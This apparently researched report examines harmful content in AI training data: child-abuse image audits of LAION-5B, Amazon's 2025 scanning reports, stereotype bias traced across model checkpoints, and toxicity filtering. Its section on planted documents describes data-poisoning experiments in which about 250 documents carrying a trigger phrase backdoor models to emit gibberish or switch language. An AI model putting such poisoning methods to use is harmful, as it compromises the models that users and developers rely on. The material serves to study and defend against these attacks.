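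Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the work in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). It began in about September 2023, when an outside party sent in links that looked suspicious. None matched known material. The PhotoDNA service accepted only about five links a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years, and the team had to choose which links to check.

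The search went roughly as follows:

1. The team selected entries with suspicious keywords or high unsafe scores and sent their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched each image and compared it with known abuse images.
2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such images, to confirm them and weed out errors.
3. It used the confirmed images to search for similar ones. LAION-5B comes with an embedding for each image, and images with similar content have similar embeddings. The nearest neighbours of each confirmed image went back to PhotoDNA.
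4. It ran candidates that PhotoDNA didn't recognise through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list. The Canadian centre checked those with the highest scores.
5. It compared the MD5 hashes in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, the third step led from 27 matches to 2,773 similar images. Of the 1,954 still online, 88 (4.5 per cent) matched known abuse images. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct, because the dataset held some images up to eight times.

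The investigation found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside bodies validated 1,008, according to 404 Media. That is one validated entry in every 5.8 million. A random sample would have needed about 17 million images for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one validated entry, and checking that sample with PhotoDNA would have taken 40 days. The targeted search found so many because it looked where such entries were likely to be, but it may have missed others elsewhere, so its count is a minimum.

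Thiel thought the true number was higher. About 30 per cent of the links the team checked no longer worked, and abuse images are more likely than most to be taken down. Thiel estimated that the dead links alone would add 30 to 50 per cent, and had a "gut feeling" that the total could be two to five times what the team had found.

The images came from a wide range of websites. MediaPost lists the content networks of Reddit, Twitter, Blogspot and WordPress as well as large adult sites, though a high percentage of matches came from sites devoted to teen models or nudity. Blocking sites in that last group would have removed many of the images, but not those on general platforms such as WordPress, which people building a general dataset are unlikely to block.

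### The cleaned re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) describes the cleaning in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*. It had computed hashes of all the images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could check images that had since gone offline, and could do so without opening any link. It compared these hashes with three lists:

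| Source of the list | Hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links matched more than one list, and the total was 2,236, or one entry in 2.6 million. Only one match came from a hashed web address, and the rest came from the images themselves.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to abuse material known to its partners, and argues that this figure refutes claims of many thousands of such links. It is an upper bound only in that some of the links are dead and some of the suspected images may be legal. The count misses abuse images that nobody has identified, because they can't be on the partners' lists, and altered copies of known images, because the matching is exact. Thiel's 3,114 hashes presumably came from images found through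 LAION-5B's own links, yet they matched only 1,714. If websites had recompressed some images between the two downloads, the hashes would have changed.

The overlap between lists gives a rough idea of how many links both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many fish in a second catch are marked. Here the Canadian list and Thiel's list are the two catches. They must share between 607 and 625 links, and dividing 1,129 × 1,714 by that overlap gives a total of about 3,100 to 3,200. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but the Canadian centre verified many of Thiel's images, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is of suspected images, some of which may be legal.

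LAION also reports that the great majority of matches had an unsafe score above 0.99, although Thiel had sent hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95. The stricter of its two cleaned versions drops every entry above 0.45, which removes only 3 per cent of the dataset. The known abuse images were therefore heavily concentrated among high-scoring entries, though scattered over many websites. Thiel's team had looked mainly at high scores, which would produce this pattern on its own, but the Canadian list was compared with the whole dataset.

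If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one and obtained a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had raised this risk in 2023. LAION removed 65 million entries from its less strict version, so the illegal ones are hidden among roughly 29,000 times as many others.

Prevalence can be far higher in datasets drawn from riskier sources. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* describes NudeNet as a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Canadian centre found about 680 images in NudeNet that the centre already knew as suspected or verified abuse or exploitation material. That is about one in a thousand, some 2,500 times the rate of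 known matches in LAION-5B. The category is somewhat broader than in the LAION counts, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

### What companies reported in 2025 and 2026

Amazon's figures for 2025 illustrate the base-rate problem. In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that it scans public web data for known abuse material before training its models. In 2025 it flagged 1,098,047 items, removed them and reported them all to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them. The other 99.6 per cent were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

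Amazon's transparency report gives the number of items scanned only as "billions". If the scan covered five billion items, the false positive rate was about 0.02 per cent, some 90 times lower than that of the detector in the table, yet only one flag in 250 was correct. Confirmed material would then make up about one item in 1.1 million, similar to the rate in LAION-5B. The rate would be one in 460,000 if the scan covered two billion items, and one in 2.3 million if it covered ten billion.

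Exact hashes would hardly produce a million false matches, so Amazon presumably used perceptual hashes with a loose setting. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". This is sensible for cleaning a dataset, since losing a million harmless images out of billions makes almost no difference, but it is a poor choice for reporting to the authorities. The false reports made up about 5 per cent of the 21.3 million that NCMEC received that year, and NCMEC could do nothing with them because they lacked any useful detail.

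The reports also misled the public about how common AI-generated abuse images are. NCMEC's form has a single box for anything related to generative AI, which Amazon ticked. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how newspapers and politicians took 380,000 Amazon reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a flood of such images. None of those reports concerned AI-generated material, and nearly all of Amazon's reports for the year later turned out not to concern abuse material at all.

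Companies other than Amazon reported much less abuse material in their training data. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 such reports from them in 2025. It doesn't give the number of items scanned or the share that people confirmed, so these reports can't be used to calculate prevalence. The confirmed share matters because Amazon's total, if unchecked, would have overstated the amount of material by a factor of 250.

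### Legal limits on auditing

The usual way to test a detector is to have people label a random sample, but for child abuse images this is a crime in most circumstances. Thiel told Hendrix that researchers may not lawfully search for the material and must report any they find. People in the field had long suspected that LAION-5B contained abuse images, but nobody had counted them. Thiel's team avoided possessing any by sending links to outside services, and viewed no abuse content, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

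This arrangement makes it possible to confirm what a detector flags but hard to measure how much it misses. Estimating recall would require someone with permission to view the images to examine a sample that no tool had flagged. Few organisations worldwide have permission to look for abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation is one, according to MyJoyOnline.

Britain has begun to loosen the rules for testing models. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explained that developers couldn't test whether their models would produce abuse images, because producing one was an offence even in a test. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise. The section covers tests of whether a technology can create illegal material or was made for that purpose. It doesn't seem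 to cover searching a training corpus for such material.

The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill two senators introduced that July, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting abuse material in scraped training data. Developers and data collectors who followed it would be protected from lawsuits over that work, except in cases such as gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Academics who audit a dataset they neither built nor use for a product would be protected only if they count as data collectors.

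Outside auditors also need access to the data. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but their developers mostly keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check.

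## From frequency in the corpus to behaviour in the model

Language models partly reproduce the word associations in their training text. If a corpus links a group more strongly with a stereotyped word than with its opposite, a model trained on it is more likely to prefer sentences that express the stereotype. It is less clear how much toxic text must be in the training data before a model can write similar text, because models can learn some behaviours from a few hundred documents in a very large corpus.

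### Stereotypes over the course of training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compares corpus counts with model behaviour and tests more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. The checkpoints come from open models such as OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training data are public.

The tests use sentence pairs from two benchmarks, 1,677 from CrowS-Pairs and 2,106 from StereoSet. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it. For example, "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" is paired with a version that replaces "lazy" with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A model with no leaning either way should score about 50.

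The smallest OLMo 2 model, which has a billion parameters, got these scores on CrowS-Pairs:

| Point in training | Share of pretraining completed | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1 |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9 |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1 |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.7 |
| After tuning on example answers | – | 59.1 |
| Final chat model | – | 59.7 |

The researchers conclude that the model acquired most of its bias in the first 6.8 per cent of pretraining. Nearly two-thirds of the rise in bias had already happened by step 10,000, when the model had been trained on 21 billion of its 4 trillion tokens.

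The untrained model's score shows a weakness of the test. A model with random parameters can't have learned stereotypes, yet it scored only 46 overall and 21 on the pairs about religion. Such a model gives every token roughly the same probability, and the length adjustment divides by the number of bytes, so the test favours sentences with longer tokens. "Christian" is longer than "Muslim" or "Jewish", which probably explains the low score for religion. Part of the later rise therefore reflects this effect fading during training. The score for religion was still only 43 at the end of pretraining, which is weak evidence that the model is free of religious stereotypes.

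### Corpus counts and model preferences

To connect these preferences with the corpus, the researchers calculated PMI for each pair, between the group and the stereotyped word and between the group and the opposite word. The difference indicates which of the two words is more strongly associated with the group in the corpus. For OLMo 2, they counted words in a random sample of its web text, and for Pythia, in the first 21 billion tokens of its training data.

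They then tested whether the model preferred the stereotyped sentence more often when the corpus leaned toward the stereotype. They used a partial Spearman correlation because a plain correlation could be misleading, since models also favour common words and certain sentence lengths. They converted every quantity to ranks, used regression to remove the variation predicted by word frequency and sentence length, and correlated the residuals.

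The untrained models did not show this correlation. From step 2,000 onward, it was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks for both OLMo 2 and Pythia. At step 2,000, OLMo 2 had completed 0.1 per cent of its pretraining and could barely predict the last word of a short passage, and its overall bias score was still below 50. The model had therefore begun to rank sentence pairs partly according to corpus counts before it showed any general leaning towards stereotypes.

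The correlation may still be small. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* plots the partial correlations without giving their values, and with about 2,000 sentence pairs even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant. The model's preference is also binary for each pair, which limits how high the correlation can be.

The paper also reports much higher correlations, between 0.80 and 0.96, but these compare a model's overall bias score with its language ability at successive checkpoints. Both rise quickly and then level off, and any two curves with that shape correlate strongly. These correlations therefore aren't evidence that corpus counts predict bias.

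Post-training changed little in these tests. In three model families, the average strength of the preference for stereotyped sentences changed by between −9 and +14 per cent, depending on the family and the type of bias. The researchers also added random noise to the word for the group, which weakened the preference, and then restored the model's original internal values at one word and layer to see how much of the preference returned. In the finished model, values taken from before post-training restored about as much of the preference as the model's own values did, so post-training seems to leave the associations in place.

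Overall scores can hide opposite changes in individual categories, though. The smallest OLMo 2 model's score fell by about 4 points for race and rose by about 5 for nationality between the end of mid-training (a short stage after pretraining) and the final chat model.

### Random seeds and data recipes

If the corpus determines a model's bias, models trained on different corpora should differ more than models trained on the same one. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* makes both comparisons. The same-corpus comparison uses ten Pythia models trained with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Their scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6 to 59.5 on StereoSet. The score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so 14 pairs account for the whole range.

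The second comparison uses 25 models with a billion parameters each, trained on 100 billion tokens from different data recipes. A recipe is a choice of sources and filters. All 25 scored above 50 on both benchmarks:

| Recipe | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| C4 | 58.2 | 60.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline (filtered Common Crawl) | 59.2 | 61.9 |
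| DCLM-Baseline, most educational 10% | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline, most educational 3% | 52.0 | 60.0 |

CrowS-Pairs scores varied only slightly more across recipes (standard deviation 1.8 points) than across seeds (1.2 points). If seeds affect the larger models as much as the smaller ones, they could account for about half the variance between recipes. Each score also has a margin of error of about 2 points.

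These results fit the view that stereotypes are spread widely across a corpus. Removing Reddit, a source with many abusive comments, hardly changed either overall score. Training on C4, which was filtered with a word list, gave a CrowS-Pairs score no lower than training on Dolma. The two corpora differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

The strictest educational filter lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7 points, more than the range across seeds, and the milder version lowered it by about 4. On StereoSet, the two filters lowered the score by only about 2 points each. Another quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 on another. A developer can apparently shift some stereotypes by discarding 97 per cent of a corpus, but quality filters don't do this reliably.

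### Limits of the correlation

The correlation with PMI can't show that the counted sentences cause the preference, because a model could also learn the link from indirect associations. The correlation also doesn't measure how much a given change in the counts would shift a model's preference.

Deliberately changing the training text is a better test of cause. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) injected controlled amounts of bias into training data. Model architectures responded differently, and some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately. The frequency of bias in a corpus evidently affects the model, but models trained on equally skewed corpora may not become equally biased.

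### Gender and occupation in Dolma and OLMo

Models may exaggerate associations as well as copy them. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared Dolma with OLMo 7B, an earlier model trained on it. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted sentences that mentioned the occupation with only male or only female words. They then gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and counted gendered words in its continuations in a similar way.

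The stereotype score measures how far the share of women is from an even split. If a quarter of the gendered texts about an occupation refer to women, the score is 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. The table shows the score for Dolma, the base model and two tuned versions. Developers tuned the first version on example answers, and the second on both example answers and people's or models' preferences between answers.

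| Sector | Dolma | Base model | Tuned on examples | Also tuned on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Protective service | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average of all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

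Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words in Dolma. The base model followed the corpus closely but mentioned women even less often, an effect Thaler and colleagues call amplification.

Some of that amplification may come from the counting method. "She called a plumber" counts as a female sentence about plumbers, although the plumber may well be a man. Such sentences pull the corpus counts towards an even split. Pronouns in a continuation of "On a typical day, the plumber" are much more likely to refer to the plumber, so the model would look more stereotyped than the corpus even if it had copied the corpus exactly. Counting only pronouns that refer to the worker would remove this problem.

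The averages also don't show a change of direction. The last model has the same average as Dolma, but it mentions women more often than men in most occupations. It still associates women less with manual jobs than with other jobs. Thaler and colleagues found that, across occupations, the corpus correlates strongly with the base model but only moderately with the tuned versions.

This result is compatible with the finding that post-training changes little, because that study compared the probabilities of fixed sentences, while this one counted who appears in text that the model wrote. Tuning can make a model write about many more women while leaving most of its ranking of occupations intact.

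### Gender preferences in neutral sentences

Models also have gender preferences in sentences where no word other than the pronoun is strongly associated with either gender. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested 28 models on pairs that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They calculated each word's PMI with "she" minus its PMI with "he" in the Pile, and dropped sentences containing any word with a large difference in either direction. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

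By this standard, the models were neutral on only 9 to 41 per cent of the sentences. Stricter limits on gendered words hardly helped. In the set of shortest sentences, the strictest limit changed the share of neutral results by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Belem and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the corpus faithfully should have no preference here, but this overlooks that one pronoun may be more common than the other overall. Subtracting one PMI from the other cancels the overall frequencies of "he" and "she". A word can therefore score zero even if "he" appears near it three times as often, as long as "he" is three times as common everywhere, as it roughly is in English Wikipedia. A model that faithfully reproduced such text would favour "he" by enough to fail the 1.65 test, although no individual word carries a stereotype.

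Pronoun frequency fits only some of the results. On two older benchmarks about occupations, all the models favoured male versions by a wide margin. OLMo 7B favoured the female versions of the newly written short sentences by 48 percentage points, but favoured the male versions by 72 points on one of the occupation benchmarks. On the short sentences, OPT favoured male versions, while the largest Pythia model, which shares part of its training data with OPT, favoured female ones. Neither the frequency of the pronouns nor their PMI with single words explains these reversals. The models must be responding to combinations of words or to the kind of sentence, which these counts leave out.

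### Stereotypes that models share

Recent models from different companies share many stereotypes. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories in ten languages from 23 models. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the rest open. Software then extracted the character's other attributes, and the researchers looked for combinations in which an extracted attribute appeared at least twice as often as it did overall.

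The study found 1,580 such associations, which 247 people in Britain rated. Each model produced 20 to 45 associations that the raters considered harmful, and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half the models. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with jobs in finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger and more capable models did no better. Some of the same models get nearly perfect scores on an older multiple-choice test of bias, so a high score on such a test is little evidence that a model's stories will be free of harmful associations.

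Le Jeune and colleagues think the overlap probably comes from shared pretraining data and similar post-training. The wide use of Common Crawl makes the first explanation plausible, but most of these developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't compare the stories with word counts from that data.

The harmful associations a model produced depended heavily on the language of the prompt. Typically, about half of them appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. The link between rural life and illiteracy, for example, appeared almost only in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries. This suggests that models do not simply apply the most common stereotypes in their mostly English training text, since they would then presumably produce much the same ones in every language.

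The number of different harmful associations in a language had no clear relation to that language's share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.18, p = 0.63). But with only ten languages, a correlation would have to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The number of associations also doesn't measure how strong each one is.

### How models learn rare text

The overall share of toxic text in a corpus can be a poor guide to what a model writes, because the model predicts each token from the words before it. Suppose 1,000 pages in a corpus of a million are abusive, and a certain coded insult appears on 300 of them and on 100 harmless pages. Abusive pages make up only 0.1 per cent of the corpus but 75 per cent of the pages with the insult. A base model that has learned this pattern will usually continue a prompt containing the insult with more abuse, but it may never write anything similar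 in reply to a question about gardening.

Repetition also gives rare text more influence. A rant pasted on 100 websites can have about 100 times as many chances to affect the model as one that appears on a single page. With enough copies, the model may memorise a passage and be able to continue its opening word for word. Deduplication reduces this risk, but FineWeb still contains copies of pages from different crawls. An audit that counts each distinct page once would understate the effect of these copies.

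Deduplication seems to matter less for gender associations. Belem and colleagues compared seven pairs of Pythia models, with one model in each pair trained on the original Pile and the other on a deduplicated version. On the shortest sentences, deduplication made the 6.9-billion-parameter model neutral more often, by 6.5 percentage points, and the 12-billion-parameter model neutral less often, by 11.7 points. The effect showed no consistent trend across sizes. This is consistent with gender associations coming from many different sentences instead of a few repeated ones. The comparison doesn't show how deduplication affects memorised abuse.

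### Planted documents

The best evidence that a tiny share of a corpus can change a model comes from deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training corpus to make the model write gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

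The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The larger models were trained on much more clean text, so the planted documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would offset the extra clean text.

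A second experiment tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. It started from a half-trained Pythia model and varied the share of planted text between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had trained on. When a single training step contained many of them, the model needed more in total to learn the behaviour. The number of training steps that include planted documents may therefore matter more than the number of documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour.

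The trigger makes these results hard to apply to ordinary text. If no clean document contains it, gibberish follows it every time, whatever the size of the corpus. The planted documents' share of the whole corpus fell more than twentyfold between the smallest and largest models, while their share of the documents containing the trigger stayed at 100 per cent. The experiments therefore show that this behaviour doesn't depend on overall share, but they don't show that 250 documents would be enough if clean text also contained the trigger. Using an ordinary phrase as the trigger and varying the number of harmless documents that contain it would test whether the behaviour depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the documents containing the trigger.

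### Toxic text that nobody planted

Malicious comments seem about as likely as ordinary ones to get into a training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) followed comments on web pages through text extraction and quality filtering, and found no significant difference in how often they got through when malicious comments replaced ordinary ones.

The finding about planted documents gives no reason to think that 250 hostile web pages about women would change how a model writes about women in general. All 250 planted documents train the model to give the same response to the same phrase, whereas 250 abusive pages from the web may differ in their targets, vocabulary and form. Most of the words in those abusive pages also appear in harmless text. A model trained on 250 hostile pages about women will also be trained on millions of other pages that mention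 women, and a larger corpus adds more of both.

Some natural toxic text is much closer to a planted trigger. An extremist slogan, a forum's private slang or the opening of a widely copied rant may appear in almost no other text. A few hundred pages containing it could plausibly teach a model how the text continues. In a corpus of a billion pages, 250 pages are one in four million, too rare for the audits of a few million pages to measure. The threshold for natural text could be higher or lower than 250, because the experiments tested only two artificial behaviours in pretraining.

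A model can also learn a pattern without showing it in normal use. The poisoned models wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent. A model could likewise learn abuse from a forum and produce it only when a prompt resembles the forum, so testing it on polite questions would miss the abuse.

### Share, absolute count and context

For general language quality, the share of bad text does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share and Δ the relative increase in perplexity, their results approximately follow a power law:

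Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*.

There is a simple reason to expect the exponent *a* to be 2. A corrupted share ε shifts the model's parameters away from their best values for clean text by an amount roughly proportional to ε. The error curve is almost flat near those values, so a small shift raises the error by an amount roughly proportional to ε². Halving the corrupted share would then cut the added error to about a quarter.

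The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but highly informative examples. In their theory, a model that gives such examples more weight also gives corrupted text more influence, and the balance between the two can produce an exponent below 2. Small amounts of corruption would then do more damage than the simple argument suggests.

However, Halder and colleagues fitted each curve to models that had seen about the same number of tokens, so doubling the share of corrupted text also doubled the number of corrupted tokens. The results therefore don't cleanly separate the effect of share from that of absolute count. The curves also changed with model size and training time. The corrupted text also differed from toxic text, since toxic text can be grammatical and need not make a model worse at predicting clean text.

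For stereotyped associations, relative frequency is better supported than absolute count. The evidence includes the link with PMI, the close match between Dolma and OLMo, and the small effect of removing Reddit, although most of it is correlational. Absolute count has experimental support only for behaviours with a distinctive trigger. In both cases, context determines which associations or rare patterns a prompt brings out.

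The difference matters when developers enlarge a corpus. Suppose a corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of text. Every percentage in an audit stays the same, and the associations a model learns should stay roughly the same too. But a slogan that was on 50 pages is now on 500, which may be enough for the model to learn it.

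## Removing toxic pages before training

Developers usually remove toxic text in several passes, starting with the one that needs the least computation. Base models trained on the remaining text write less abuse, but several experiments suggest that they are worse at recognising it, and that removal alone does little to make a finished chat model safer.

### From web addresses to single tokens

Filtering by a list of web addresses takes the least computation, because a developer can do it before extracting any text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites FineWeb and the training data of Meta's Llama 3 as examples of corpora built with such lists. For the Reddit part of Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues excluded 26,123 banned or sexual communities, including any where more than 10 per cent of posts were tagged "not safe for work". Stormfront and Kiwi Farms make up tiny shares of C4, which suggests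 that blocking notorious sites removes only a little of the abuse.

Word lists work on any site but miss abuse that avoids the listed words, as Elazar and colleagues found when they ran a classifier on C4.

Classifiers can take account of context, but they need more computation per page. Some developers have used commercial ones. DeepMind filtered the training data for its Gopher model with Google's SafeSearch, which mainly catches pornography. Perspective API limits how many requests a user can send, so *Data, Data Everywhere* trained a small model to imitate it. The small model's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. It presumably makes many of the same mistakes as Perspective, along with some new ones.

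A newer method is to have a large language model label a sample and then train a small classifier on the labels. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, used it to build GigaLekh, a Hindi corpus of about 90 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 rated the toxicity of 320,000 documents on a five-level scale. The whole corpus has more than 260 times as many documents, and rating them all this way would have cost too much. The researchers therefore added a classification layer to a small existing Hindi model and trained only that layer on Qwen's ratings. *Safety Pretraining* ran two detectors on each page and kept the higher score, which catches more harmful pages but also raises more false alarms.

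Filters can also remove single sentences instead of whole pages, as Dolma's makers did. For *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) collected 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Only 16 per cent of the tokens were in sentences that the classifier rated almost certainly toxic, and 46 per cent were in sentences with a score close to zero. Deleting these documents whole would discard almost three clearly harmless tokens for every clearly toxic one.

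Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried two ways of filtering individual tokens, the smallest unit of training text. Loss masking keeps an unwanted token in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

### How a threshold becomes a loss of data

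When a developer removes every page that scores above some cutoff, the share of pages lost is the height of the threshold curve described earlier, read at that cutoff.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured five points on this curve. They used Perspective to score a version of C4 without its word-list filter, then trained a model on the pages that remained at each cutoff. The last column gives the change in the model's average score on question-answering tests.

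| Perspective cutoff | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

A cutoff of 0.5 removed 24 per cent of this text. *RealToxicityPrompts* had used the same tool and cutoff on OpenWebText and flagged 2.1 per cent of documents. The corpora differ, and toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, which would widen the gap if the first figure counts text and the second counts documents. These differences don't seem enough to explain an elevenfold gap. The two teams probably also differed in how they handled long documents or how they combined Perspective's scores for insults, threats and profanity. Readers learn little from a published cutoff unless the developer also reports how much text it removed.

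Filters for training data often have much lower cutoffs than filters for moderating comments. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for training data, and recommends 0.7 to 0.9 for moderation. Lower cutoffs are reasonable for training data because losing one harmless page out of billions matters less than silencing someone by deleting a harmless comment. The mistakes still matter if they fall mostly on one group's writing, and detectors do treat some groups worse than others.

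How much the cutoff matters depends on the score distribution. Dolma's sentence scores cluster near 0 and near 1, so moving the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 should change little. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.0004, as in the test described earlier, removed about five times as much text, because many sentences score just above zero. Soldaini and colleagues also found that their quality, toxicity and duplicate filters removed mostly different text, so the losses compounded. Three unrelated filters that each remove 20 per cent would leave about half the corpus.

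*Apertus* removed the 5 per cent of documents ranked most toxic in each of nine languages, rather than every document above a set toxicity score. Suppose 1 per cent of pages are toxic in one language and 10 per cent in another, and each classifier ranks its pages perfectly. Removing 5 per cent from each would mean that four out of every five pages removed in the first language were harmless, while half the toxic pages in the second remained.

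The Apertus team trained each language's classifier separately, on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same in Polish as in Spanish, and it isn't the probability that a page is toxic in either language. A quota avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of pages within each language. It also lets a developer know in advance how much text will be left. The team didn't apply the filter to code, mathematics or text that had already passed an educational filter, and most of the corpus's 1,811 languages got no toxicity filter.

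GigaLekh uses a fixed cutoff and excludes every document with a toxicity score of 4 or 5. This removed 498,892 documents, which were 0.6 per cent of the total but held 1.7 per cent of the tokens, because they averaged about 3,100 tokens each and the others about 1,100. A longer document has more room for toxic text, and some kinds of toxic text, such as erotic stories, may be long. Its makers kept the removed documents in a separate file so that others can study them, which takes almost no extra work and lets outsiders check the filter's mistakes.

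### The case for removal

The case for removing toxic pages before training rests on four premises:

1. A base model trained on less toxic text writes less of it.
2. The removed pages teach a model little else that it needs.
3. Later training can't reliably suppress what a model learned in pretraining.
4. A model can learn to recognise and refuse harmful material without having read much of it.

Removing toxic pages before training would be unnecessary if post-training were fully reliable. *Safety Pretraining* argues that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that post-training teaches a model to withhold toxic text but doesn't remove its ability to write it. Li, Chen and colleagues agree but recommend nearly the opposite of removal. They argue that if post-training can't delete a model's knowledge of toxicity, developers might do better to strengthen that knowledge, which would give post-training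 a clearer representation of toxicity to act on.

### Early evidence from Longpre and colleagues

Longpre and colleagues ran the first large test of these premises. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the data at a time. Models trained on more strictly filtered data produced less toxic output, consistent with the first premise, but they were also worse at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning (further training) on labelled examples. The models that did best at this task were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the 8 per cent of C4 with the *lowest* toxicity scores.

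In the table above, question answering generally got worse as the toxicity filter got stricter, which counts against the claim that the removed pages teach little of value. Longpre and colleagues point out that the models may have had less text to learn from. But what a filter removes evidently matters as well as how much, since a quality filter that removed 27 per cent of C4 raised the average score by 1.2, while the toxicity filter that removed 24 per cent lowered it by 2.0.

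Books may be part of the explanation. In the Pile, they scored high for profanity and sexual content but also for quality. Removing them reduced toxic output more than removing any other source except possibly Common Crawl, and it lowered question-answering scores by 2.7. If a detector groups novels with abuse, removing what it flags will seem to harm performance more than removing abuse alone would. These results are therefore better evidence about filtering whole documents with Perspective than about removing toxic pages in general.

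### Adding 4chan to C4

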